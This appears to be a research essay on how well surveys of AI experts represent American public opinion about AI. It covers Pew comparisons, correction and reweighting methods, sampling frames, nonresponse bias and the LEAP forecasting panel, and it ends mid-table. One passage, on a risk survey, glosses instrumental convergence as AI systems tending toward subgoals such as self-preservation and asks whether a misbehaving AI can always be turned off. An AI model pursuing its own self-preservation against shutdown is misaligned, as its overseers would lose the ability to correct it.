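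Members of the public are also more likely to have no opinion. A third were unsure whether AI would harm or benefit them, compared with 9% of experts. Excluding unsure respondents hardly changes the gap in expected benefit, since 84% of the remaining experts and 36% of the remaining public expected to benefit. Excluding them makes more difference on the question of how well AI designers take women's views into account. In total, 44% of experts and 27% of the public answered at least "somewhat well", but about four in ten members of the public were unsure. Without them, the public figure rises to about 45%. Some experts were presumably unsure too, so their figure would also rise, but much of the apparent disagreement comes from unsure respondents.

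### The size of the error

Suppose a newspaper in 2024 had only the expert survey and reported its results as public opinion. The table shows the error this would have produced on six questions, all worded so that a higher figure means more worry. The expert figures were on average 14.2 points lower than the public's, and the last column shows the error that remains after adding 14.2 points to each expert figure.

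| Answer | Experts | Public | Error (points) | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | −36 | −21.8 |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 25% | 56% | −31 | −16.8 |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% | −20 | −5.8 |
| Government will not go far enough in regulating AI | 56% | 58% | −2 | +12.2 |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% | 0 | +14.2 |
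| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | +4 | +18.2 |
| Average size of error, ignoring sign | | | 15.5 | 14.8 |

If both groups were random samples, chance would rarely account for more than about 4 points of any gap. The three large gaps are therefore real, but the three small ones could be partly or entirely due to chance.

The correction reduces the average error by less than a point. It improves the three estimates that were badly wrong but makes the three that were nearly right worse. No other constant correction would do better on average, since any value between 2 and 20 points gives the same average error of 14.8 and any value outside that range gives a larger one.

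Even this is too generous, because the newspaper needed all six public figures to calculate the correction. In practice it would have to calculate the correction from questions both groups had answered and apply it to one only the experts had answered. Doing this for each question in turn, with the correction based on the other five, gives an average error of 17.8 points, which is worse than using the raw expert figures. The correction does slightly improve the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, from 21.1 to 18.8 points.

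A different set of questions would produce different numbers, and a constant correction would fail badly on questions with favourable answers. Adding 14.2 points to the 47% of experts who were more excited than concerned gives 61%, but the public figure was 11%. The newspaper could subtract for favourable answers and add for unfavourable ones, but the gaps also vary widely among questions of the same form. For example, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said AI would drive better than people who drive for a living, while 16% and 14% said it would write songs better than people who do that for a living.

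Adjusting for the makeup of the expert sample works a little better in principle, since it doesn't assume that every gap is the same. Among the experts, 53% of men and 30% of women were more excited than concerned. If half the sample had been women, the expert figure would have been about 42% instead of 47%, which removes about a sixth of the 36-point gap with the public. The share expecting a positive effect on the country was 63% among expert men and 36% among expert women, and the same adjustment removes about a sixth of the gap with the public on that question too.

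### Forecasts of subjective experience in AI

Expert and public answers were much closer on the far more speculative topic of subjective experience in AI. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 researchers who had published at leading AI venues and a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). They told respondents that a system has subjective experience if it perceives and feels things from its own point of view, for example by seeing, hearing, or feeling pleasure or pain.

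Respondents saw one of two versions of the forecasting question. In the first, they gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience already existed, and the probabilities that one would exist by 2034 and by 2100.

| Date | Researchers: median | Researchers: mean (standard deviation) | Public: median | Public: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 12.5% (22.4) | 5% | 16.3% (23.7) |
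| 2034 | 25% | 34.0% (31.7) | 30% | 36.2% (31.6) |
| 2100 | 70% | 61.1% (34.5) | 60% | 57.6% (36.5) |

AI researchers' and the public's forecasts are similar in both level and spread. For 2100, their means differ by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, so whether someone is an AI researcher is a poor predictor of their forecast. Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups' overall forecasts, but this doesn't show that the forecasts are equal. If half of each sample saw this version of the question, the researchers' mean for 2100 could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points below the public's to 9 points above it.

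In the second version, respondents gave the year by which the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The median answers in both groups were 2030 for 10% and 2050 for 50%. For 90%, the median was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The public's median was therefore a 90% chance by 2075 in this version and a 60% chance by 2100 in the other. The public's long-range answers differed much more between the two formats than they did from the researchers' answers. Dreksler and colleagues point out that respondents could not answer "never" in the second version, which may have made their dates too early.

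In the survey, the median estimate of the probability that AI will never have subjective experience was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public, a statistically significant difference.

The two groups may also have had different reasons for similar forecasts. Most of the public thought that AI would need subjective experience to work at a human level as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list that most researchers thought required it. Many members of the public would therefore see a convincing AI therapist as strong evidence of subjective experience, while most researchers would see it as weak evidence. If such systems spread, the public's forecasts could rise while the researchers' stayed the same, and the two would no longer match as they did in 2024.

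Nor did similar forecasts lead to similar policy preferences. The survey asked what developers and governments should do about AI with subjective experience:

| Statement | Researchers who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate immediately | 41% | 66% |
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% | 41% |

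Experts and the public differed by 25 points on whether AI with subjective experience should be regulated immediately. In the Pew surveys, held a few months later, they differed by 2 points on whether the government would go far enough in regulating AI. These questions are different, since a person can doubt that the government will do enough without wanting a law immediately, and the surveys also recruited different kinds of experts. The close agreement in Pew would have been a poor guide to how well experts represent the public on regulating AI with subjective experience.

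### American opinion in 2026

Pew's comparison of experts and the American public dates from 2024, and pollsters have asked the public about AI many times since. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent polls, all based on random samples. The table lists four of them, plus a February survey from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The figures for the Gallup and Ipsos polls come from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* and Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

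| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Positive | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | Negative or positive impact on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Gallup, 4–11 May | More harm or more good | just under 40% | 9% | about half |
| Pew, 22–28 June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 39% |
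| Ipsos, 9–13 October | Bad or good for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

As Roser emphasises, every poll finds more negative than positive views. The size of the margin is far less certain. The favourable share ranges from 9% to 42%, mainly because some pollsters offer a middle answer and others do not. In Pew's June survey, which offered one, 37% said they were equally concerned and excited.

Quinnipiac and Gallup both asked about AI's harm and good within two months of each other. Quinnipiac's unfavourable share was about 15 points higher than Gallup's, and its favourable share was 25 points higher. People who would choose a middle answer if offered one apparently lean favourable when they have to pick a side. Quinnipiac polled by telephone and Gallup surveyed its panel online, which may explain part of the difference.

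Offering a middle answer can also change the gap between experts and the public. In Pew's 2024 surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited was 36 points higher among the public than among experts, and 38% of each group chose the middle answer. Without that option, the gap would have stayed at 36 points if those respondents had split evenly in both groups. It would have been 74 points if all of them in the public had chosen concern and all of them among the experts had chosen excitement. In the opposite case, the concerned share would have been 2 points higher among experts. These extremes are unlikely, but the published figures do not rule out a forced-choice gap much larger or smaller than 36 points.

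Questions about catastrophe are even harder to compare. In September 2026, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" According to Roser, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser takes this to mean that 73% believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That reading is reasonable, but the question measures concern rather than probability, so the result can't be compared directly with the researchers' median of 5%.

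General questions also combine opinions that people hold separately. In its September poll, CBS News found Americans optimistic about scientific advances in AI but worried about jobs. Someone who holds both views may call AI good or bad for society depending on which one comes to mind first.

### Why the 2024 gap is out of date

Public opinion has changed since Pew compared it with expert opinion, more on some questions than others. The June 2026 figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the February figures come from Gottfried and colleagues.

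| Answer | Experts, 2024 | Public, 2024 | Public, 2026 | Gap in 2024 (points) | Gap if experts have not moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | 52% (June) | 36 | 37 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% | 71% (June) | 25 | 32 |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 53% | 62% | 67% (February) | 9 | 14 |
| Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% | 59% (February) | 4 | 4 |

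The last column assumes that expert views did not change between 2024 and 2026, which nobody has checked. AI systems improved greatly in that time, and experts had at least as much reason as anyone to reconsider. In the newer survey that Sandle reports, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which suggests that some experts did change their views.

Adding the old 25-point gap to a new expert result gives the right estimate for the public only if both groups have moved by the same amount. Suppose a pollster repeated the jobs question with experts in 2026 and 60% now expected fewer jobs. The estimate for the public would be 85%, 14 points above the actual figure of 71%. If the experts had stayed at 39%, the estimate would be 64%, 7 points too low.

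Opinion can shift within groups even when the total is stable. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose by one percentage point between 2024 and 2026, but Pew Research Center found that it rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Distrust of companies stayed at 59% because a fall from 60% to 53% among Republicans offset a rise from 59% to 65% among Democrats, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

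Distrust of the government's ability to regulate AI fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 20 among Democrats. Pew conducted the 2024 surveys before the presidency changed hands, so part of these shifts probably reflects who governs. Experts' answers would have changed like the public's only if experts had a similar partisan split and reacted similarly to the change of government.

The changes have not been steady either. In Gallup's poll, the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, and Semafor notes that attitudes had been improving for two years before that. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share calling AI bad for humanity rose from 47% in August 2026 to 52% in December, after failures in major transport and banking systems, according to *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026) on the Russian news site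 Lenta.ru. With 1,000 people in each poll, a 5-point rise would be barely larger than chance usually produces.

Comparing results from different pollsters can create an apparent trend or hide a real one. Semafor reports that nearly eight in ten people in the Gallup survey of May 2026 expected AI to reduce US jobs over the next decade. A month later, 71% of Pew's respondents said AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. The difference between those two results is about as large as the change in Pew's own figure since 2024.

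Public opinion on some subjects has shifted faster than the general mood about AI. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October. The survey found sharp rises in the share who expect AI to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years, with young adults driving the change. Public responses to the question about concern and excitement had moved by one point in two years, so a correction based on that question would have missed those rises.

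## Whom the expert and public samples represent

The target population is the group a pollster wants to describe, and the sampling frame is the list from which the pollster draws names. In a probability sample, such as Pew's public panel, everyone on that list has a known chance of selection. For a quota sample, the pollster takes volunteers until there are the right numbers in each group, such as men and women or young and old. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easy to reach. Any of these samples can have nonresponse bias, which arises when people who decline would have answered differently from those who take part.

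The Harvard book talk shows how far off a convenience sample can be. Its audience gave a median probability of about 50% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment, while 1,321 of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% on nearly the same question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection among the likely reasons for the gap, along with small changes to the question and the two years between the surveys. People who attend a talk about AI ending humanity are presumably already worried about it.

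Quotas prevent only some of these errors. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues bought their US public sample from an online platform that set quotas for age, gender, race and region. They warn that its members may still differ from other Americans in their comfort with technology, which is a weakness in a study of attitudes to AI. Samples that match the nation as a whole can also misrepresent small groups within it. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) cites British health surveys in which one agency's results put smoking among Bangladeshi women at 1% and another's at 6%, with no such discrepancy for the majority group. But pollsters can at least compare a public sample with a census.

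### Nobody has a list of AI experts

No census of AI experts exists, so each research team decides who counts as an expert when it chooses a sampling frame. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people with arXiv preprints in four AI categories. This frame included scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. Of the respondents, 4.7% said their job involved AI only slightly, and 32 said it did not involve AI at all. Grace and colleagues used a narrower frame of people who had published at six selective venues.

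| Survey | Frame | Invited | Answers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors of 2022 papers at six leading AI venues | 20,066 | 2,778 |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Authors of AI preprints, 2020 to early 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | Mostly authors at one conference, plus doctoral students, LinkedIn contacts and safety fellows | 1,090 | 111 |
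| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | Students finishing one graduate AI course | about 690 | 425 |

The students had by far the highest response rate, at 62%, but this makes them representative only of their course, and just 11.8% of them worked directly in AI. Specialist groups can be even harder to reach. *Expert Survey* (2025) reports only 53 responses from specialists in AI reliability and security, despite extensive outreach, and some of those may have come from people who were forwarded the survey by colleagues.

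A sampling frame of technical authors leaves out most lawyers and policy researchers who work on AI, as well as company staff who do not publish. Whether this changes the results depends on the question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed authors at two machine-learning conferences and notes that they do not represent AI as a whole. It also cites a broader survey in which the median date for an even chance of machines matching people was nearly the same for roboticists (2065) and other AI experts (2061). When Grace and colleagues widened their frame from two venues to six in 2023, authors from the original two held much the same opinions as the full sample.

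Employers seem to matter more than venues. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), and almost none named environmental damage. More than three-quarters of the sample worked in universities or research organisations, so the overall figures mostly describe academics.

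Expert surveys can produce different results because of their questions as well as their sampling frames. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name their single biggest worry about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. They offer this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives. But the result doesn't contradict the survey by Grace and colleagues, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, because a researcher can accept that estimate and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

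The expert and public samples may also come from different places. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers from 92 countries, 11% of whom were in the UK, with surveys of the British public. They found that the UK researchers did not differ markedly from the rest, which largely resolves the problem in this case.

### Who answered the survey of AI researchers

Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. They received 2,778 replies, or 15% of the working addresses. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started their survey. The responses they used amount to 4.3% of all invitations, compared with 13.8% for Grace and colleagues.

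Grace and colleagues put much of their effort in the 2023 survey into reducing nonresponse bias. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They tested a $50 reward on a pilot group and offered it to everyone after it raised the response rate. They also compared public information on 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. Industry researchers were 61% as likely to respond as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%.

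*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier survey, similarly found that respondents were less cited than non-respondents and more likely to be academics. Surveys of this kind therefore underrepresent senior people and the companies that build the largest systems.

These imbalances probably have little effect on the 5% median. Academics and industry researchers both gave a median of 5% for extinction, so changing their proportions would barely move it. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave 10%, so including more of them would raise the overall median, if anything. Women expected less extreme outcomes than men, but they make up only about a tenth of the field. Suppose women are 10% of invitees and 6.6% of respondents, and the share who give extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance is 20 points lower among women than among men. Correcting for women's underrepresentation would then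 lower the overall share by only 0.7 points.

The comparison cannot detect differences of opinion between people with the same sex, employer and citation count. For example, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined the survey after reading its questions, which he thought took the perspective of "AI-doomers". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused an earlier questionnaire, from a 2012–13 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, calling it biased and a waste of time. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that Müller and Bostrom then sent personal emails pressing 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, and three did, which is too few to support any conclusion about the others.

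It is possible to work out how different the non-respondents would have to be. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave extinction-level outcomes at least a 5% chance. Respondents were 15% of those contacted, so the share in the whole group is:

0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × share among non-respondents

The overall share answering 5% or more would fall below 50%, taking the median below 5%, if the share among non-respondents were under about 48.6%, which is nine or ten points lower than among respondents. This would happen if about one in six non-respondents stayed away because they thought the risk was below 5%, and the rest resembled the respondents. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents declined because of their opinions. If all of them would have answered below 5%, the overall share would be 53%, slightly more than the 50% needed to keep the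 median from falling below 5%.

The survey is good evidence that concern about extinction is common among published AI researchers, but weaker evidence that the typical researcher puts the chance at 5%. Even if only 30% of non-respondents gave such outcomes a 5% chance or more, about a third of the researchers contacted would still hold that view.

Critics also disagree about the direction of any bias. Dietterich's complaint implies that expert surveys include too many alarmed respondents, while *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that they may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Both could be right, since people who expect AI to become very powerful have more reason to expect extreme outcomes, good or bad.

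### Experts who know the safety literature

Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* shows how strongly an "expert view" can depend on who is in the sample. Respondents rated the claim that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. The full sample, which was two-thirds academic, averaged 3.13, leaning slightly toward agreement. A sample split equally between safety researchers and industry professionals would have averaged 2.57, leaning toward disagreement.

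The safety group almost certainly had only seven members, because every average reported for it is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57, for example, is 11/7). Most of the safety researchers in the survey came from the Cambridge fellowship in which Field did the work. The industry averages are all multiples of 1/14, which suggests a group of fourteen. These groups are too small to represent safety research or the AI industry, although a difference of nearly two points on a five-point scale is unlikely to be due to chance.

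Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, such as self-preservation. 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and about 37% knew at least a little about it. The abstract incorrectly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. Respondents more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Similarly, 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) thought that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

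Some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, as Field suggests, but the correlation of −0.23 between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers. The seven safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Their low ratings imply a correlation of about −0.39 between being a safety researcher and thinking the risks overstated. If being a safety researcher correlated at 0.5 with knowing the term, that alone would produce a correlation of about −0.2 between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated, even if knowledge made no difference within any group.

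Grace and colleagues have a larger sample but the same ambiguity. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave extinction a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about them. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that concern may have prompted the thinking. Their figures for a related question are unreliable because two tables contradict each other. In one, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, while in the other, the same group's median is 5%.

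Expert estimates of AI risk depend on who counts as an expert. A pollster who defines expertise as skill in machine learning will get a group less worried about AI risk than one who defines it as knowledge of AI safety, and neither definition is evidence of which group is closer to the public.

### Expertise or demography?

Experts also differ from the public in ways that have nothing to do with AI. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues recorded the make-up of both of their samples:

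| Characteristic | Students | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 81% | 49% |
| White | 41% | 75% |
| Asian | 48% | 5% |
| Black | 3% | 13% |
| Cognitive or analytical work | 97% | 25% |
| People-oriented work | 1% | 22% |
| Manual work | almost none | 14% |

The students were also younger, richer, more urban and more liberal. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues accept that technical knowledge, socialisation during training, demography and values are all possible explanations for the students' greater support for using AI.

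Sex is the easiest characteristic to examine because Pew Research Center reports men's and women's answers separately in both of its samples. If experts and the public differed only because most experts are men, experts would answer like members of the public of the same sex.

| Answer | Expert men | Public men | Expert women | Public women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned | 53% | 15% | 30% | 7% |
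| More concerned than excited | 11% | 46% | 24% | 55% |
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 81% | 31% | 64% | 18% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 35% | 52% | 45% | 63% |

Sex is a minor cause of the difference between experts and the general public. The gap in the share who were more concerned than excited is 36 points overall, 35 among men and 31 among women. Expert women were also more positive about AI than men in the general public on all four questions.

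### A worked example of reweighting

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to groups that are too small in it. Each person's weight is:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

In the invented example below, 80 of 100 experts are men, the public is half men and half women, and everyone rates AI's risk from 0 to 100.

| | Men | Women | Average |
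|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' risk rating | 30 | 45 | 33 |
| Public's risk rating | 50 | 60 | 55 |
| Weight for each expert | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | |
| Experts' rating after weighting | 30 | 45 | 37.5 |

Before weighting, the experts' average is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 45 = 33, and the gap with the public is 22 points. After weighting, the gap is 17.5 points, about a fifth smaller. This remaining gap is the average of the 20-point gap among men and the 15-point gap among women. Weighting by sex cannot reduce it, however many experts answer.

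Weighting also makes the average less precise. Each of the 20 women now counts four times as much as each man, so chance differences among a few people affect the result more. The weighted average is only about as precise as an unweighted average of 64 experts.

Comparisons of experts and the public often weight only the public sample. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) weighted the public's answers to represent US adults, but its AI researchers were the 524 of 3,030 invitees who responded, without weighting. Pew did much the same. This is reasonable if the aim is to describe each population as it is, since most AI researchers really are men. Weighting experts to match the public's demographics would instead estimate what experts would say if the profession had the public's make-up and nothing else about it changed.

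### People who are missing from the sample

Weighting works only if the sample includes enough people from each group. The published figures imply that only one of the 425 students did manual work. To match the public's 14%, that student would have to count as about 60 people, and the weighted sample would be only as precise as an unweighted sample of about 47 students. If this one person switched from strongly supporting the use of AI to strongly opposing it, the weighted average would drop by 0.56 points on the five-point scale, nearly half the gap between the students and the public on that question.

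A manual worker who is finishing a master's degree in computing would also be a poor substitute for a warehouse packer who left school at 18. If the expert sample has no manual workers, weighting is impossible, because no weight can turn zero answers into 14% of a sample. An analyst could instead use a statistical model, perhaps by estimating how manual and office workers differ in the public and applying that difference to experts. But this assumes that manual work affects attitudes in the same way among people trained in AI, and the expert sample has no data to test that assumption.

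Weighting the public sample to resemble the students is more promising than the reverse. About a quarter of the public sample, some 880 people, did cognitive work, and many of them must also be young men with degrees and good incomes. Comparing these people, once weighted, with the students would show how much of the gap remains between experts and otherwise similar people outside AI. It would not produce an estimate of public opinion from expert answers, because the expert sample would still lack manual workers.

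Even if the samples matched perfectly on demographics, experts' views could differ from the public's because AI training changes what people think of AI, because people who already like AI are more likely to choose the training, or both. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues surveyed students at the end of their course, when both effects would be present. Also surveying them on the first day, along with similar students taking a different course, would help separate the effects. If the AI students were already much more favorable to AI than the others on the first day, the course could not have caused that difference.

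Some adjustments can also remove part of the effect of expertise on opinion. AI skills lead to well-paid jobs, and people with well-paid jobs have less to fear from automation. Weighting experts to match the public's incomes removes that effect from the comparison, along with any difference in background. Any adjustment that improves predictions is worth making if the goal is only to predict public answers, but losing this effect is a problem if the goal is to learn whether knowledge of AI makes people less worried.

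### The older dispute about experts and risk

Psychologists have argued about the same problems in research on other hazards. In *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001), Rowe and Wright reviewed the nine empirical studies then available. They found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had weak methods, and in the later ones the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic traits that affect risk ratings.

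Much of the conventional view of how experts judge risk came from hazard research by Slovic and colleagues, whose expert group had only 15 members, from a mixture of fields. In 2002 the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg called the resulting belief that experts simply judge risk by expected deaths an urban legend. He objected that the group was too small and doubted that its members were experts on most of the hazards they rated. A specialist in one chemical may know little more than a lay person about handguns or nuclear power.

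With only 15 experts, an average rating has a margin of error of about half a standard deviation. That could easily reorder hazards with similar ratings, but it is unlikely to explain the most famous result, in which experts ranked nuclear power twentieth of 30 and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it first. Whether those 15 people represented experts in general is a much harder question, and a larger sample from the same mixed sampling frame would not have answered it.

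Slovic's side also had better evidence than the sample of 15. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) compared lay people with toxicologists, who are plainly experts on chemical risks, and still found large differences. This answers Sjöberg's objection about doubtful expertise, but it does not by itself answer the one about demography, because toxicologists differ from the public in more than their knowledge of toxicology. The toxicologists' views also varied by whether they worked in industry, universities or government, much as AI researchers' views do.

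The critics were closer to right about accuracy. In *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) compared how well a larger and more uniform group of experts, insurance underwriters, and a group of university students judged the risks of life-threatening events. The underwriters were only slightly more accurate.

Recent AI surveys that recruit thousands of researchers have solved the problem of tiny samples. Subgroups can still be small, though, and Field's seven safety researchers are a smaller group than the panel that Sjöberg criticised. Pew's large samples show gaps of more than 30 points between experts and the public, and these gaps persist within each sex. Rowe and Wright's doubt about whether the two groups differ at all therefore no longer applies to general attitudes towards AI.

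Selecting experts by their papers at leading venues only partly resolves doubts about their expertise. These researchers certainly know machine learning, but they may have no special knowledge of unemployment, inequality or human extinction, which surveys ask about. Sampling frames that include economists, sociologists and safety researchers handle this better, but they mix groups with very different views.

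Demographic confounding has received the least attention. Pew's breakdown by sex rules out sex as a simple explanation, but differences in income, occupation and job security are the most likely reasons for experts and the public to disagree about work. Testing these would require an expert survey that records all three characteristics and a public sample with several hundred people who resemble the experts in all of them.

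## What expert forecasting panels show about public forecasts

Most surveys of AI researchers question each person once, often asking for forecasts that nobody can check for decades. A forecasting panel asks the same people repeatedly for numerical forecasts of events with a deadline. The first continuous panel of AI experts also has a separate sample of the public, so readers can compare expert and lay forecasts directly and examine whether the more accurate group's forecasts indicate what the other group expects.

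### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Its first three surveys included 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute found them through citation rankings, top-rated conference papers, a standing panel of prominent US economists, companies that build leading models or have raised large sums for AI work, and think tanks. It wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, so its target was narrower than AI researchers in general.

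The panel's sampling frame had 4,013 names, and about 7% of them had completed a survey. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophe, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of those invited. Weighting brought these shares to 12% and 16% and hardly changed the results.

The institute also invited 67 superforecasters, of whom 60 took part. It recruited 1,400 US adults separately to get the public's forecasts, rather than inferring them from either group. Most of these adults had put a lot of effort into the institute's earlier projects on an online research platform. Republicans over 50 and people with only a high-school education were scarce, so the institute invited more of them. It also weighted the answers by age, gender, race, income, education and party.

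Those weights cannot correct for an unusual interest in forecasting, and LEAP's public sample seems unusual. In spring 2026, 42% of its public respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In Pew's 2024 survey of a random sample, 17% did. The two expert samples barely differed (57.5% in LEAP and 56% in Pew). Different answer options could explain some of the 25-point difference between the public samples, but a reader who took LEAP's volunteers for typical Americans could badly underestimate the gap between experts and the public.

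Each monthly survey has five or six questions. Respondents see background information, past figures and the rules for judging each outcome. The median time spent on a survey was 44 minutes for experts, 90 for superforecasters and 29 for members of the public.

The institute rewards accuracy with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. If p is the stated probability, the penalty is (1 − p)² when the event happens and p² when it does not. For someone who believes the probability is q, the expected penalty is:

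q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

A forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when she states the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 20% chance, she expects a penalty of 0.16 if she says 20%, 0.20 if she says 0% and 0.25 if she says 50%.

### Medians and two kinds of spread

When the answer is a quantity, such as the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, LEAP respondents give a central estimate, which they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the true value. For work hours, the median central estimate was 18% among experts and 10% among the public.

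Two kinds of spread lie behind the experts' 18%. The middle half of experts gave central estimates from 9% to 30%, which shows how much they disagreed. The typical limits of an individual expert's own range were 9% and 28%, which shows how unsure each of them was. To combine the two, the institute fits a probability distribution to each person's answers and pools the distributions. It then divides the pooled variance:

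total variance = average of individuals' variances + variance of individuals' averages

The variance in forecasts combines uncertainty within people and disagreement between them. Across LEAP's questions, uncertainty made up 49% of the variance among experts and 37% among the public. Relative to how much they disagreed with each other, members of the public were surer of their own forecasts than experts were. A headline that gives only the median omits both kinds of spread. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the institute's summary of a later wave, though the firm sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in how they are portrayed.

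A related 2026 study of AI's economic effects, circulated by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), divides the variance differently. It too surveyed the public separately, with 401 people from the platform that LEAP used, alongside economists, 38 superforecasters, 27 AI industry professionals and 24 policy researchers. Where LEAP separates people's uncertainty from their disagreement, the NBER study first separates scenarios for the pace of AI progress. Its illustration has two forecasters of economic growth, with standard deviations in brackets:

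| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0% (0.9) | 2.0% (0.6) |
| B | 10% | 6.0% (0.9) | 2.4% (0.6) |

Pooling A and B gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Average growth is 7.6% if progress is rapid, 2.24% if it is not, and 3.58% overall. The variance between scenarios is therefore:

0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39

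The total variance is 6.05, so 89% of it comes from not knowing which scenario will happen. Another 3% comes from A and B disagreeing about growth within a scenario, and 8% from each one's uncertainty about that growth. LEAP's method would instead compare A's overall forecast of 4.4% with B's of 2.76%, and attribute 11% of the variance to disagreement.

The NBER approach could help explain a gap between experts' and the public's growth forecasts. If the public expects less growth than experts do, it may think rapid AI progress is unlikely, or it may think even rapid progress would do little for the economy. A year of conspicuous breakthroughs could close the first kind of gap but might not close the second. A pollster who measured only the overall gap could not tell which kind it was.

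### How the three groups' forecasts compare

The table gives each group's median forecasts from LEAP, with the interquartile range in brackets where the Forecasting Research Institute reports it. The figures for drugs and electricity come from the institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles, 2030 | 20% (10–40) | 8% (3–25) | 12% (5–29) |
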